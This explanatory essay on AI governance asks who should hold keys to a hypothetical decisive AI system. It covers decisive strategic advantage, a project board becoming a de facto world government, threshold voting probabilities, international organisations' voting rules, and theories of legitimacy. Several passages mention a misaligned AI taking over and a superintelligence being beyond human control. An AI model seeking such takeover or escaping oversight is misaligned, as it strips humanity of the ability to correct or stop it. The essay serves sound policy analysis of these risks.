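# Who should hold the keys to a decisive AI system: great powers, all states, firms or publics

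## What a decisive AI system is and what it means to hold a key

A decisive AI system is one capable enough that whoever directs it could impose their will on the rest of the world. Such a system is still hypothetical, but people who work on AI governance take the idea seriously because of the power it would give its controller. One proposed safeguard is joint control, in which several parties each hold a key and none can use the system alone. A key is a formal power to authorise, stop or change what the system does. Possible holders include a few great powers, a leading state with its allies, all states together, the companies that train the most capable models, those companies' shareholders, and citizens.

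### Decisive strategic advantage

Such a system would give its holder what an older term calls a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead in technology and other respects sufficient to enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Capability alone does not make an AI system decisive, because the lead is relative to what others have. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, if two rivals own equally capable AI systems, neither system is decisive, but either might become so if the other disappeared.

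Dominating other states is also harder than destroying them. A state with a large nuclear arsenal can ruin its enemies but cannot make them obey, because they can retaliate. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two kinds of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" lets a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence survives, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" also upends the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to one state's will, which might happen if AI could find every missile submarine and mobile launcher. A decisive AI system gives its holder a strategic monopoly or something close to it. Under subnuclear dominance, a state without a key still has its missiles as a last resort, so it matters less to that state who holds the keys.

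### How a project could become a government

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe the link between AI projects and world government in *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from the research organisation Forethought. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which is AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas.

Their argument assumes that alignment is achievable, meaning that developers can make an AGI act on the values or instructions they choose. Somebody then has to choose these, and the first project to build AGI needs a model specification (some companies call theirs a constitution), which states how the system should behave and whose instructions it follows. The specification will be unclear in places and need amending, so somebody must also settle doubtful cases and approve changes. The project's own governing board is the most obvious body to do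 this, so by default the board would control the AGI and the later systems that the AGI builds.

If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, progress may feed on itself in an intelligence explosion and lead quickly to superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Running 10,000 copies of it would match the working time of a million researchers. They base their case, however, on an overall speed-up of only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. This much smaller figure leaves a good deal of room for bottlenecks such as scarce chips and slow experiments.

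Forethought suggests that, with a large enough lead, the project might automate over 99% of the economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that this is speculative. If it is roughly right and nobody restrains the project in time, its board would at some point decide what happens next for the world. The board could hand power back by publishing the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or giving them to political leaders, or it could keep that power. By then it would be a de facto world government, operating under a voting rule that the project's founders wrote for a research project.

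### What the argument needs

The conclusion depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the intelligence explosion. Speed is the rate at which capabilities improve, and scale is how long rapid improvement lasts and so how capable the resulting system is. Concentration is the extent to which the project can manage without outsiders, such as the firms that make its chips. Nobody knows how high each would be. Forethought claims only that high values for all three can't be ruled out on present evidence, and the note has no model or data to support a stronger claim. MacAskill and Hadshar also call an intelligence explosion "fairly likely" but don't argue for this in the note.

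Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote on 30 November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. If the gap is three months and the leader's research suddenly runs ten times faster, the leader will have made two and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace by the time the follower reaches the point where the speedup began. That would be a formidable lead in software, but the leader would have had only three months to turn it into factories, robots or weapons, and other governments would have had the same three months to notice and react. Much of the disagreement about decisive strategic advantage is about whether that is long enough. A company can also slow this process on purpose. Anthropic plans a trial 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research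 on more capable successors, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports.

MacAskill and Hadshar list several outcomes in which no project becomes a world government. Progress may hit hard bottlenecks, competitors may soon catch up, or the effects may arrive slowly enough for existing governments to cope. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, may take over, in which case the board would govern nothing. Or the world may respond in an enlightened and coordinated way. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have since raised a doubt about the argument's starting point. In an essay that The Business Times quotes, they warned that even a perfectly aligned AI, if it were vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control". If they are right, holding a key to such a system might not give anyone control over it.

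It also matters who builds the system. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has far more hard power and can watch and seize the company. A single state's project has no government above it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold essential chip-making components until they get the model weights. A consortium of governments is even harder to check because it has more hard power, might include the whole chip supply chain, and leaves fewer adversaries outside. Sharing a project among governments makes it less likely to become an autocracy but more likely to become a world government. MacAskill and Hadshar accept this trade-off and prefer a coalition of democracies, but they hold their recommendations weakly, and Forethought published the note as work in progress.

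### Keys, rosters and thresholds

A key can be a vote, a signature or a cryptographic code. The roster is the list of key holders together with the rule for joining and leaving it. The threshold is the minimum number of holders who must agree before something happens, written k-of-n for k holders out of n.

If five holders, A to E, share a system with a threshold of 3-of-5, any three of them can act, which gives ten possible trios, but no two can act on their own. Three refusals block a decision. At 4-of-5, two refusals are enough, and at 5-of-5 every holder has a veto. The same counting works for any number of holders, and a higher threshold generally protects better against abuse but causes more delay. The group can also make A an approver, a holder who must always consent. Under 3-of-5 with A as approver, only six trios can act, and A can block any decision alone.

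Weighted voting gives holders unequal numbers of votes, which can obscure how much power each one has. Suppose A has 50 votes, B and C have 20 each, and D and E have 5 each, with 70 votes needed to act. A can act with either B or C. Nobody can act without A, because the other four have only 50 votes between them, so A is in effect an approver. D and E can never change a result, because their votes bring A only to 60, and if B or C joins A, there are already enough votes to act. Although D and E hold keys, they are in practice excluded states, meaning states that have no key or too few votes to affect decisions.

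The rule for changing the roster of key holders deserves as much attention as the threshold. If any three of the five can expel a member, A, B and C can remove D and E after a single quarrel and decide alone from then on.

The comparison of candidate key holders assumes that the locks work, but whoever owns or runs the machines may be able to bypass the locks.

### Using, stopping and changing the system

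A key can give its holder three different powers. The first is to use the system by setting it a task, such as designing a vaccine or disabling another country's air defences. The second is to stop its operation or training. The third is to change its model specification, which alters how it behaves from then on and whose instructions it follows.

There is no reason why halting a system and using it should require the same threshold of approval. A mistaken halt does harm, but the holders can usually reverse it, whereas a mistaken use may be irreversible. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, sets different approval rules for stopping and restarting in her design for a project under the US government. Any member of the technical staff who suspected extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run, longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval,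 and a board would decide whether to resume. She suggests requiring a supermajority for resuming and for other consequential steps that may be irreversible. She also tries to confine the board to technical safety, so that it could forbid the use of a model without deciding how the government uses it strategically, though she concedes that no clear line separates the two.

The power to change the specification can override the other powers. Suppose the five holders require three keys to use the system, one to stop it, and only two to amend the specification. Two holders, D and E, could then amend the specification so that the system takes instructions from them alone, and the three-key rule for use would no longer protect the other holders. Amending the specification must therefore require at least as many keys as using the system.

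In late 2026 companies hold most of these powers over the most capable systems. At Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, seven founders control 50.1% of general shareholder votes, while a separate trust can elect and remove most of the board. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation controls the company through a board that is almost identical to the company's own, according to the critics' page *OpenAI Report Card*. The companies decide when to pause training, and Amodei has asked that the US government also be given the authority to halt development. The government already has some say over use, but how much is disputed. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two unnamed people who said that the administration determines which companies get the latest models, and a White House official who denied that it approves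 releases.

### Four tests for a roster

Legitimacy can mean the right to make binding decisions for others, or other people's acceptance of that right. People may accept and obey a body that has no right to rule them, and philosophers disagree about whether the right comes from consent, fair procedure or good results. Legitimacy is hardest for companies to establish. Forethought objects that corporate governance was not designed for political power and has not been tested in that role. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Görgen (2026) complained in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord left audits to the companies' own boards, gave no public authority the power to impose sanctions, and sidelined the governments of the Global South.

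Speed is how quickly key holders can reach a decision. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a US system for urgent intelligence messages, set up in 1959, that within a year cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. That system only had to inform one government, whereas key holders in several capitals would also have to confer. If a rival is a few months behind, a group that takes that long to agree loses its lead.

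Key holders collude when they act together for their own benefit, against other holders or outsiders. A footnote in the LessWrong copy of the Forethought note *Thoughts on AGI and world government* gives a deliberately simple model of how requiring more leaders to cooperate reduces the risk of autocracy. If each leader has a 20% chance of authoritarian impulses, and all n leaders must cooperate to make the project autocratic, the chance of autocracy is 0.2 to the power n, or 0.16% for four leaders. This calculation is valid only if the leaders go wrong independently, which they may not if they face the same crisis or can bargain together. The model also leaves out the case in which four leaders without authoritarian impulses agree on something that suits their own countries and harms everyone else's.

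The remaining test of a roster is how much incentive it gives excluded states to build a rival system or attack the existing one. Forethought expects that the prospect of a world government would make outsiders readier to steal model weights, cut corners on safety or launch strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly predict that satellites would easily spot the site of an American crash programme for superintelligence, and that China would not wait to be dictated to. The Forethought note proposes giving outsiders major benefits and credible reassurance about their sovereignty. Benefit sharing, which gives states without keys a portion of the system's income, access or products, is the easier of the two to deliver. A group that could dominate the world would find it hard to make a credible promise to respect sovereignty, because outsiders would have no means of holding it to its word once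 it had its advantage.

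## How the number of keys and the voting rule trade speed against abuse

A threshold can fail in two ways. Enough holders may agree to an action that harms outsiders or the other holders, or so many may refuse, stall or haggle that the group cannot act when it needs to. A higher threshold makes the first failure less likely and the second more likely, and basic probability gives a rough idea of by how much.

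### The threshold formulas

Suppose n holders decide independently and each has a probability p of approving some proposed abuse. The abuse goes ahead if k or more approve. If C(n, i) stands for the number of ways to choose i holders out of n, then

P(abuse) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n.

Now let q be the probability that a holder refuses an action that the group needs. The action fails if more than n − k holders refuse, since fewer than k then remain to approve it:

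P(blocked) = Σ C(n, j) × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from n − k + 1 to n.

The simple model of autocracy in the Forethought footnote, 0.2 to the power n, is the abuse formula with p = 0.2 and k = n.

Under a 3-of-5 rule with p = 0.1, the chance that exactly three holders approve is 10 × 0.001 × 0.81, or 0.0081. Four approvals add 0.00045 and five add 0.00001, for a total of about 0.0086. Three refusals are enough to block the group, so with q = 0.1 the chance of obstruction is the same. The table repeats this calculation for other rules. Its last column gives the average wait for enough approvals if every holder eventually agrees and each holder's reply time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one day.

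| Rule | Abuse goes ahead | Needed action blocked | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 | 0.8 days |
| 4-of-5 | 0.0005 | 0.08 | 1.3 days |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 | 2.3 days |
| 10-of-15 | 0.0000002 | 0.002 | 1.0 days |
| 15-of-15 | practically zero | 0.79 | 3.3 days |

Requiring all five key holders to agree nearly rules out abuse, but it blocks two in five needed actions. Requiring two thirds of fifteen holders to agree allows even less abuse, blocks fewer needed actions, and takes less than half as long. The share of holders who go wrong stays closer to 10% in a larger group, so it rarely reaches the two thirds needed for abuse or the 40% needed to block an action. These figures seem to favor handing out more keys.

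Nobody has measured p or q for a group of this kind, and the results depend heavily on them. Giving each holder a 0.1 chance of approving an abuse assumes that most holders would reject it. But some abuses would be popular, such as one that enriches ten members at the expense of five. If each holder has a 0.6 chance of approving, the abuse passes with probability 0.68 under 3-of-5 and 0.40 under 10-of-15. Only unanimity keeps the probability low, at 0.08 with five holders.

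### Holders who act as one

Like the Forethought model, the formulas assume that holders decide independently, and the gain from extra keys depends almost entirely on that assumption. Suppose that with probability 0.2 all the holders act as a single bloc, which approves the abuse with probability 0.1, as a single holder would. The chance of abuse is then 0.2 × 0.1 plus 0.8 times the figure in the table, which gives 0.020 for 5-of-5, 0.020 for 10-of-15 and 0.027 for 3-of-5.

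Abuse has become about 100,000 times more likely under the 10-of-15 rule. A stricter threshold or another fifteen keys would not help, since no threshold stops holders who all say yes together. Halving the probability of a bloc to 0.1 would cut the risk roughly in half. Partial blocs create a similar risk. If the fifteen holders belong to three alliances of five that always vote together, 10-of-15 amounts to 2-of-3, and the probability of abuse is 0.028.

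The choice of holders therefore matters more than their number. A rival adds much more protection against abuse than a new member that always votes with an existing one. But a group can't make itself safe just by adding rivals, because they are also more likely to refuse needed actions. If distrust among the holders raises each one's chance of refusing (q) from 0.1 to 0.4, a 3-of-5 group fails to take a needed action 32% of the time instead of 0.9%.

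### Decision costs and external costs

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built a theory of constitutions on this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they ask which voting rule a rational person would choose before knowing what the votes will be about. The person faces two kinds of cost, both of which depend on how many members of the group must agree.

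External costs are the losses a person expects from other people's decisions. They are highest when any single member can act for everyone. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where anybody can order repairs to their own street and all taxpayers share the bill, so everyone orders too many. External costs fall as more people are required to agree, and reach zero at unanimity, where each person can veto whatever would hurt them.

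Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise steeply near unanimity. Under a low voting threshold, members who demand too much can be replaced in the deal by others. Under unanimity, every member's consent is required, so each can hold out for the whole gain. Buchanan and Tullock also count bargains that are never made as decision costs, so the blocked actions in the table belong in this category.

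The best rule is the one with the lowest sum of the two costs. Simple majority has no special status in this scheme, and the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, adds that unanimity would always be the rational choice if decision costs were negligible. The best rule also depends on the kind of decision. The chapter on constitutions recommends something close to unanimity for decisions that could severely harm someone, such as taking away property rights. Decisions about how to use a decisive AI system surely belong in this group, because the potential damage to an outvoted state is almost unlimited.

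A person can also decline to join. If the voting threshold is too low, members can expect more harm from the group's decisions than from everyone acting privately. If it is too high, bargaining uses up the benefits, so only thresholds in between are acceptable. For a state invited to share a decisive system, declining would usually mean racing to build one or trusting whoever wins. The worse those alternatives look, the wider the range of voting rules the state should be willing to accept.

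Buchanan and Tullock argue that people agree on fair rules because they don't know whether they will be in the winning or the losing coalition on future issues. They say their analysis has little relevance where sharp social divisions make coalitions predictable, and where one coalition already has a clear advantage when it writes the constitution. Joint control of AI would have trouble meeting their condition, because governments negotiating over a decisive system would know who their allies are and who has the best AI companies. They would probably bargain over the rule as they would over territory.

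Later work also corrects the two economists' smooth curves. *The Value of Formalism*, a draft paper by Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013), calculates external costs with a probabilistic model. In one simulation, 100 voters belong to three groups, of which one tends to lose from a proposal, one to gain and one to break even. The external cost to a typical voter is roughly flat for thresholds below 45, falls sharply between 45 and 55, and is close to zero above that. Several thresholds well short of unanimity are therefore about equally safe, so there is little reason to accept the decision costs of the highest ones.

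That finding is less reassuring when proposals come in a series that makes some groups better off at the expense of others. Under a low threshold, an early and fairly harmless version passes. Under a middling threshold, that version fails and a later one passes that does the losing group more harm, so over part of the range a higher threshold raises external costs. Dougherty and colleagues also assume that voters do not change their behaviour to suit the rule, but governments certainly would.

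*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) applies the same reasoning to organisations of states, using the term "exploitation costs" for external costs. As before, a higher threshold makes decisions harder to reach, because more states must agree, but lowers exploitation costs, because the majority can outvote fewer states. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), Posner and Sykes predict lower thresholds in organisations whose members are alike, and in those made up only of rich states, because rich states tend to give more weight to the future.

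Posner and Sykes find every major voting system unsatisfactory, they argue, because it is hard to design one that decides efficiently and also protects members' legitimate interests. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a total price that rises with the square of the number they cast, so that a minority that cares strongly about an issue can outvote a majority that cares little. They concede that it may be too unusual to adopt soon. It would also be a flawed way to control a decisive AI system, because a state that expected to gain control of the world would pay almost any price for votes.

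### How international organisations vote

*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) classifies the founding voting rules of 266 organisations that states set up between 1944 and 2005. The categories are unanimity, where every state has a veto, majority voting, where every state has an equal vote and none can block a decision alone, and weighted voting. About 45% of the organisations used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting, according to a table that Forethought reproduces from this data. The rest of Forethought's overview needs more caution, because its author calls it a rough note and took much of the information from conversations with language models.

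Smaller organisations and those concerned with security more often chose unanimity. A group controlling a decisive AI system would probably be small and concerned with security, which suggests a veto for every member, but the comparison is imperfect because the typical small organisation in the data handles something like fisheries or trade. Organisations also tend to apply their strictest voting rules to money, security and amendments. NATO decides by unanimity. The Council of the European Union passes most laws with 55% of member states representing 65% of the population, but requires unanimity on security and tax. The International Monetary Fund needs 70% of votes for investment decisions and 85% to amend its articles or change members' quotas, and only the United States has enough votes to block the 85% decisions alone.

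Organisations do not always follow their formal voting rules. The World Trade Organization provides for majority voting but decides by consensus, meaning that a proposal passes if no member objects. In an earlier working paper, Payton argued that states negotiate with the likely result of a formal vote in mind, so the formal rule helps determine whether they adopt consensus procedures. Gould (2016) notes that consensus has become more common and that democratic governments value it because it lets them strike bargains in secret. But in a survey that Forethought cites, people working at international organisations thought that consensus rules made their organisations worse at solving problems.

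One reason ordinary organisations favour unanimity may not apply to an AI system controlled by several key holders. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* presents a model in which nobody can force a sovereign state to carry out a decision it voted against. In this model, unanimity is the best rule in a wide range of cases because states generally comply with decisions they have accepted. With a cryptographic threshold, however, the system acts once k holders have signed, whether or not the others cooperate. Majority decisions would therefore be easier to carry out than in existing organisations, and an outvoted state would have more to fear from them.

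The right to leave would also protect outvoted states less than it usually does. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that, among organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses are more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where they decide unanimously. They interpret the clauses as protection for weak states, which will join if they can leave when policy turns against them. A state that left a group controlling a decisive AI system would lose its vote but still be subject to the system's power.

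### Measuring voting power

A voting power index measures how often a member's vote decides the result. The best-known one, devised by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, is based on every order in which the members could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, exactly one member's arrival gives the coalition enough votes to win. A member's index is the share of orders in which its arrival does so.

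In the earlier example of weighted voting, A has 50 of the 100 votes and needs either B or C to act. D and E never tip the result, so only the order of A, B and C matters. Of the six possible orders, A completes the winning coalition in the four where it comes second or third. In the other two, A comes first and whichever of B and C comes second completes it. A therefore has an index of 0.67 with half the votes, B and C have 0.17 each, and D and E have zero.

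The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members, and a resolution needs nine votes, including those of all five permanent members. If members vote in a random order, an elected member is decisive only when the five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members come before it. There are C(9, 3) = 84 ways to choose those three, and the eight members before it and the six after it can each come in any order, so its Shapley-Shubik index is 84 × 8! × 6! ÷ 15!, or about 0.0019. The ten elected members together have less than 0.02, which leaves about 0.196 for each permanent member, more than a hundred times as much as an elected one.

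The index assumes that every order is equally likely, which is another form of the independence assumption. It also treats abstention as opposition, though a permanent member can abstain and let a resolution pass, and it doesn't reflect the ability of any seven elected members to block a resolution together. Even so, it gives a much better idea of who runs the Council than a list of its fifteen members. *Optimal voting rules for international organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2022) derives a council with veto-holding permanent members from a model of an organisation that has to enforce its own rules, so the Security Council's unequal design may be more than an accident of history.

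### Why a major state becomes an approver

In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that vetoes would return even if the founders of a system for governing AI chips left them out. They describe chips with a built-in processor that enforces rules about what the chips may compute. The chips would accept a change to the rules only if enough parties had signed it cryptographically. In the basic design, every member of a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must sign. The main alternative is a k-of-n vote, in which a change needs k of the n votes and some approvers might hold more votes than others.

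Aarne and Petrie object to the k-of-n vote because other members could combine against any major state that cannot block a change by itself. They could, for example, slow down a type of chip that this state mainly uses, or force a leading AI developer to share its technology. Nobody knows how to write a rule that guarantees future rules will be neutral. A major state would foresee this and refuse to join without enough votes to block changes, which would in effect make it an approver. Aarne and Petrie put the number needed at n − k votes, but it is n − k + 1. Under a 10-of-15 rule, five refusals still leave ten approvals, so a state needs six votes to block a change alone.

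With fifteen votes in total, only two states can hold six each. If five states all insist on a blocking share, the threshold has to exceed 80% of the votes. With fifteen votes, that means a 13-of-15 rule in which each of the five holds three votes and nobody else has any. The alternative is to name the five as required approvers, as the Security Council does. With p = q = 0.1 and independent members, the Council's rule lets an abuse through with a probability of about 0.0000001, but it blocks a needed action with probability 0.41, the same as unanimity among five. The ten elected members add protection against abuse but do nothing to reduce obstruction by the permanent five.

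A new restriction also needs the consent of the approver least worried about the danger, and a larger set of approvers is likely to include someone less worried. Rules expire after, say, three months so that all chips install the latest version, and chips without valid rules lock down. Without a safeguard, any approver could therefore extort the others by withholding its signature. To prevent this, the basic design lets some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the old rules, so that no single approver can shut down everyone's chips. Aarne and Petrie note that with only three approvers, two could still combine to extort the third.

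Some large states do join organisations in which others can outvote them. The United Kingdom has about 3% of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and no member of the International Monetary Fund except the United States can alone block a decision that needs 85% of the votes. A member that loses a vote in these lending institutions loses some money or influence. States have kept their vetoes where hard power is at stake, as in NATO, so the approver argument is more convincing for a decisive system than for a bank.

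Aarne and Petrie allow for an exception. Governments might accept a supermajority that can overrule any one state if they were unsure which of them it would be used against, since it would also be a check on a state that grows too powerful. Buchanan and Tullock's theory requires this uncertainty, which is more likely to exist while the race is close than after one state has pulled ahead.

Smaller states have too little leverage to demand individual vetoes. Aarne and Petrie propose that these states act together as one collective approver, which would give them a reason to cooperate. Under the same assumptions, adding this sixth approver to five major powers would raise the probability of blocking a needed action from 0.41 to 0.47.

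## What would give key holders the right to decide

A voting rule settles how key holders reach a decision, but it gives people outside the group no reason to accept the result. Under a 13-of-15 rule, five powers could bind billions of people who never chose them. There are four main accounts of what could give such a group the right to decide: states consented to it, citizens authorised it, everyone it affects has a say, or it protects people's interests better than the alternatives.

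The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane weigh versions of these accounts in their 2006 article *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. They treat legitimacy as a weaker demand than justice. People who disagree about justice may still need a common institution, and they can have moral reasons to support one that falls short of their ideals. A roster of key holders could therefore be far from ideal and still be legitimate. But most of the institutions they have in mind, such as the World Trade Organization, rely on governments to carry out their decisions. The controllers of a decisive system would not, which is a good reason to hold them to a higher standard.

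### Consent of states

On the traditional view in international law, a body may bind only the states that agreed to it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) provides that a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. If five powers signed a treaty to share a decisive system, they would acquire duties to each other but no rights over the other 188 members of the United Nations. To meet this standard, a group of key holders would need the consent of every state the system could coerce, and that consent would have to cover the powers they actually use.

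Buchanan and Keohane object that state consent is often worth little, because many governments do not represent their citizens and weak states may have no realistic choice but to sign. For example, according to Forethought's overview of international organisations, the major trading powers formally withdrew from the previous trade agreement when the World Trade Organization was founded in 1995, so any country that wanted to keep its trading benefits with them had to join, whether or not it liked the terms. Signing also does not guarantee influence afterwards. Custer, Heinzel and colleagues point out in *Good Governance and the Legitimacy of International Organizations* that powerful high-income countries are still overrepresented on the boards and staff of international organisations.

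A defender of consent can reply that these are faults in how states obtain it. The Vienna Convention already voids a treaty procured by an unlawful threat of force, though it has no such rule for economic pressure. Buchanan and Keohane themselves keep a stricter version, the continuing consent of democratic states, as one condition among several. For a decisive system, the weight of consent depends heavily on when a state gives it. A small state that signs while several projects are still close has some bargaining power, so its consent carries some weight. After one project has pulled ahead, it is hard to tell whether a state that signs has consented or surrendered.

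### Democratic authorisation

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes two ways to justify rule over citizens. Input legitimacy comes from decisions that reflect what the governed want, and output legitimacy from decisions that solve their common problems. To have input legitimacy, every key holder would have to answer to voters who can remove it and who have enough information to judge what it did with its key.

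Scharpf adds that outvoted people accept a majority's decision as binding only if they see the majority as part of the same political community. He doubted that even Europeans shared enough of an identity for this, and the condition is very hard to meet for the whole world. An election also authorises a government only over its own voters. If Americans and Germans elect leaders who then share a decisive system, people in India have not authorised those leaders to decide for them.

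Some also doubt that majorities would protect democracy. In a 24-country survey that Forethought cites, 64% of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the military. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AI project, the share was 31%. Forethought infers that a global democracy might raise the risk of authoritarianism. The inference is fairly weak, because the figure combines two kinds of rule and the question was about people's own countries, not about giving one person control of the world. A constitution can also prevent a majority from making some decisions, such as cancelling elections.

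Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* raises another objection, that any legitimate democratic process would start by asking whether to build such a machine at all. It cites an exercise in which Anthropic and a nonprofit asked around 1,000 Americans to help revise the constitution of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, but Anthropic kept the power to decide whether and how to use their answers. Amodei has said that some form of joint governance by democratically elected governments may be the right direction, but that it would be "the work of years". He has also said he would not yet give legislatures input into the constitution because they are so slow.

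The usual answer to Obsolete is that one country's voters cannot choose a world without the technology if a rival would build it anyway. That is a fair point about what voters can choose, but they should judge for themselves whether the race is unavoidable, since the companies that say so are competing in it. Democratic authorisation of a roster of key holders should therefore cover the decision to build the system as well as the rules for its use.

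### A say for everyone affected

Elections leave out foreigners, and the all-affected principle is meant to correct this. In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the political scientist Robert Dahl stated it as the principle that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. A decisive system would affect everyone, so a group of key holders would satisfy the principle only if every living person had some way to influence their decisions, for example through a government that represents them or a citizens' assembly.

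Robert Nozick attacked the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he gives the case of a woman with four suitors, whose choice of husband will change all their lives, yet none of them should get a vote on it. A natural reply is to narrow the principle to people whom a decision-maker can coerce, which leaves out the suitors because the woman has no power to rule them. The narrower version also leaves many people out of ordinary decisions, such as foreigners who lose sales when a country changes its taxes. But it would still give everyone a say in decisions about a decisive AI system, because its controllers could coerce anyone.

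Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) identifies another difficulty with giving a vote to everyone affected. Who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends in turn on who has a vote. Goodin proposes including everyone who might be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda, which would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. That sounds absurd for a town council, but it fits a decisive AI system better because such a system puts nearly everyone at risk.

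The principle does not require equal votes. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power in proportion to their stakes in a decision. International lenders usually give the most votes to the members that contribute the most money. For a decisive system, proportionality could instead mean giving more power to people in countries that can neither build one nor deter its use, because they may have the most to lose.

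Forethought warns that under one person, one vote, the fastest-growing country could seize power, because advanced AI might allow very rapid population growth through digital citizens or artificial wombs. It therefore prefers fixed voting weights. These would gradually stop matching the real population, so a roster of key holders would need a way to revise them that no member could exploit.

### People who are not yet born

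Most of the people a decisive system would affect may not exist yet. Forethought uses this to argue that a worldwide democracy would be only slightly better than a coalition of democracies, because neither would represent animals, digital minds or future beings, who it says make up most beings with moral status. It calculates that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more.

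Comparing groups by orders of magnitude is a poor way to count people's claims to a say, though it may be a reasonable way to measure moral diversity, because the billionth voter probably adds few new values. If a coalition represents 800 million people, 7.2 billion others have no vote, and each of them has as strong a complaint as the first person left out of a smaller group. No coalition can include people who have not been born, but that does not justify excluding people who are alive.

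Trustees could vote on behalf of future people, but it is unclear how they would know what those people will want. If the trustees' votes reflected the number of future people, they would outvote everyone alive, and whoever appointed them would hold the real power. A few trustees with the power to delay a decision would be much less dangerous than a large voting bloc.

Key holders should therefore avoid settling questions that later generations could settle for themselves. Forethought proposes an interim arrangement with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a certain number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did in the 1970s, so that people born in the meantime have a chance to take part. Forethought also suggests a strict test for irreversible acts, such as permanently fixing the model specification. However, a group that already dominated the world could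 ignore an expiry date. The founders would have to build the expiry into the system, so that it stopped taking the group's instructions after that date without a new mandate.

### Competence in protecting people's interests

The last account judges a ruler by results. Its appeal is that key holders can protect the interests of future people, who cannot consent or vote. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate over a person if that person would act better by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. On this view, passengers in a storm have reason to obey the ship's captain, whether or not they elected the captain.

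Buchanan and Keohane break competence down into conditions that outsiders could check. An institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights. It must provide benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative, and its conduct must roughly match its declared aims and procedures. It must also give outsiders reliable information, so that they can contest its record and press it to change its goals. Key holders would therefore need at least a published mandate and records of how they used the system, open to inspection by people they do not appoint.

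Even a ruler who governs well may have no right to rule. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time without answering to anyone. A population protected by a benevolent group with a decisive system would be in much the same position. Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), criticise the tendency to judge AI governance by its outcomes alone and neglect procedure. Seth Lazar separates the questions of what power is used for, how it is exercised and who exercises it, and a good answer to the first does not settle the others.

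No candidate has governed with a decisive AI system, and an incompetent group might be impossible to remove by the time its incompetence became clear. The best available evidence of competence is how the candidates have handled ordinary political power. On this basis, Forethought considers governments far more legitimate than companies, and democracy the best form of rule anyone has tried.

A defender of competence can reply that a ruler does not need a perfect record if every realistic alternative is worse, and that competence can justify limited powers even if it cannot justify general rule. Scharpf's account helps identify those powers, because it holds that output legitimacy works best where people share an interest and is much weaker where a decision benefits some people at others' expense. Almost everyone gains if a competent body halts a dangerously misaligned system. People have no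 similar common interest in how to divide the wealth a decisive system creates or in whose army it should disarm, so expertise alone gives nobody the right to decide those things.

### What makes people accept an institution

Acceptance is a factual matter, and researchers have measured it for existing international organisations. The survey mentioned earlier, which linked consensus rules to worse problem-solving (Panke, Polat and Hohlstein 2022), covered about 1,000 delegates from about 50 organisations, according to Forethought's summary. Delegates usually speak for member states, so the respondents were not mainly the organisations' own staff. Each rated their own organisation's legitimacy and problem-solving on a scale of agreement.

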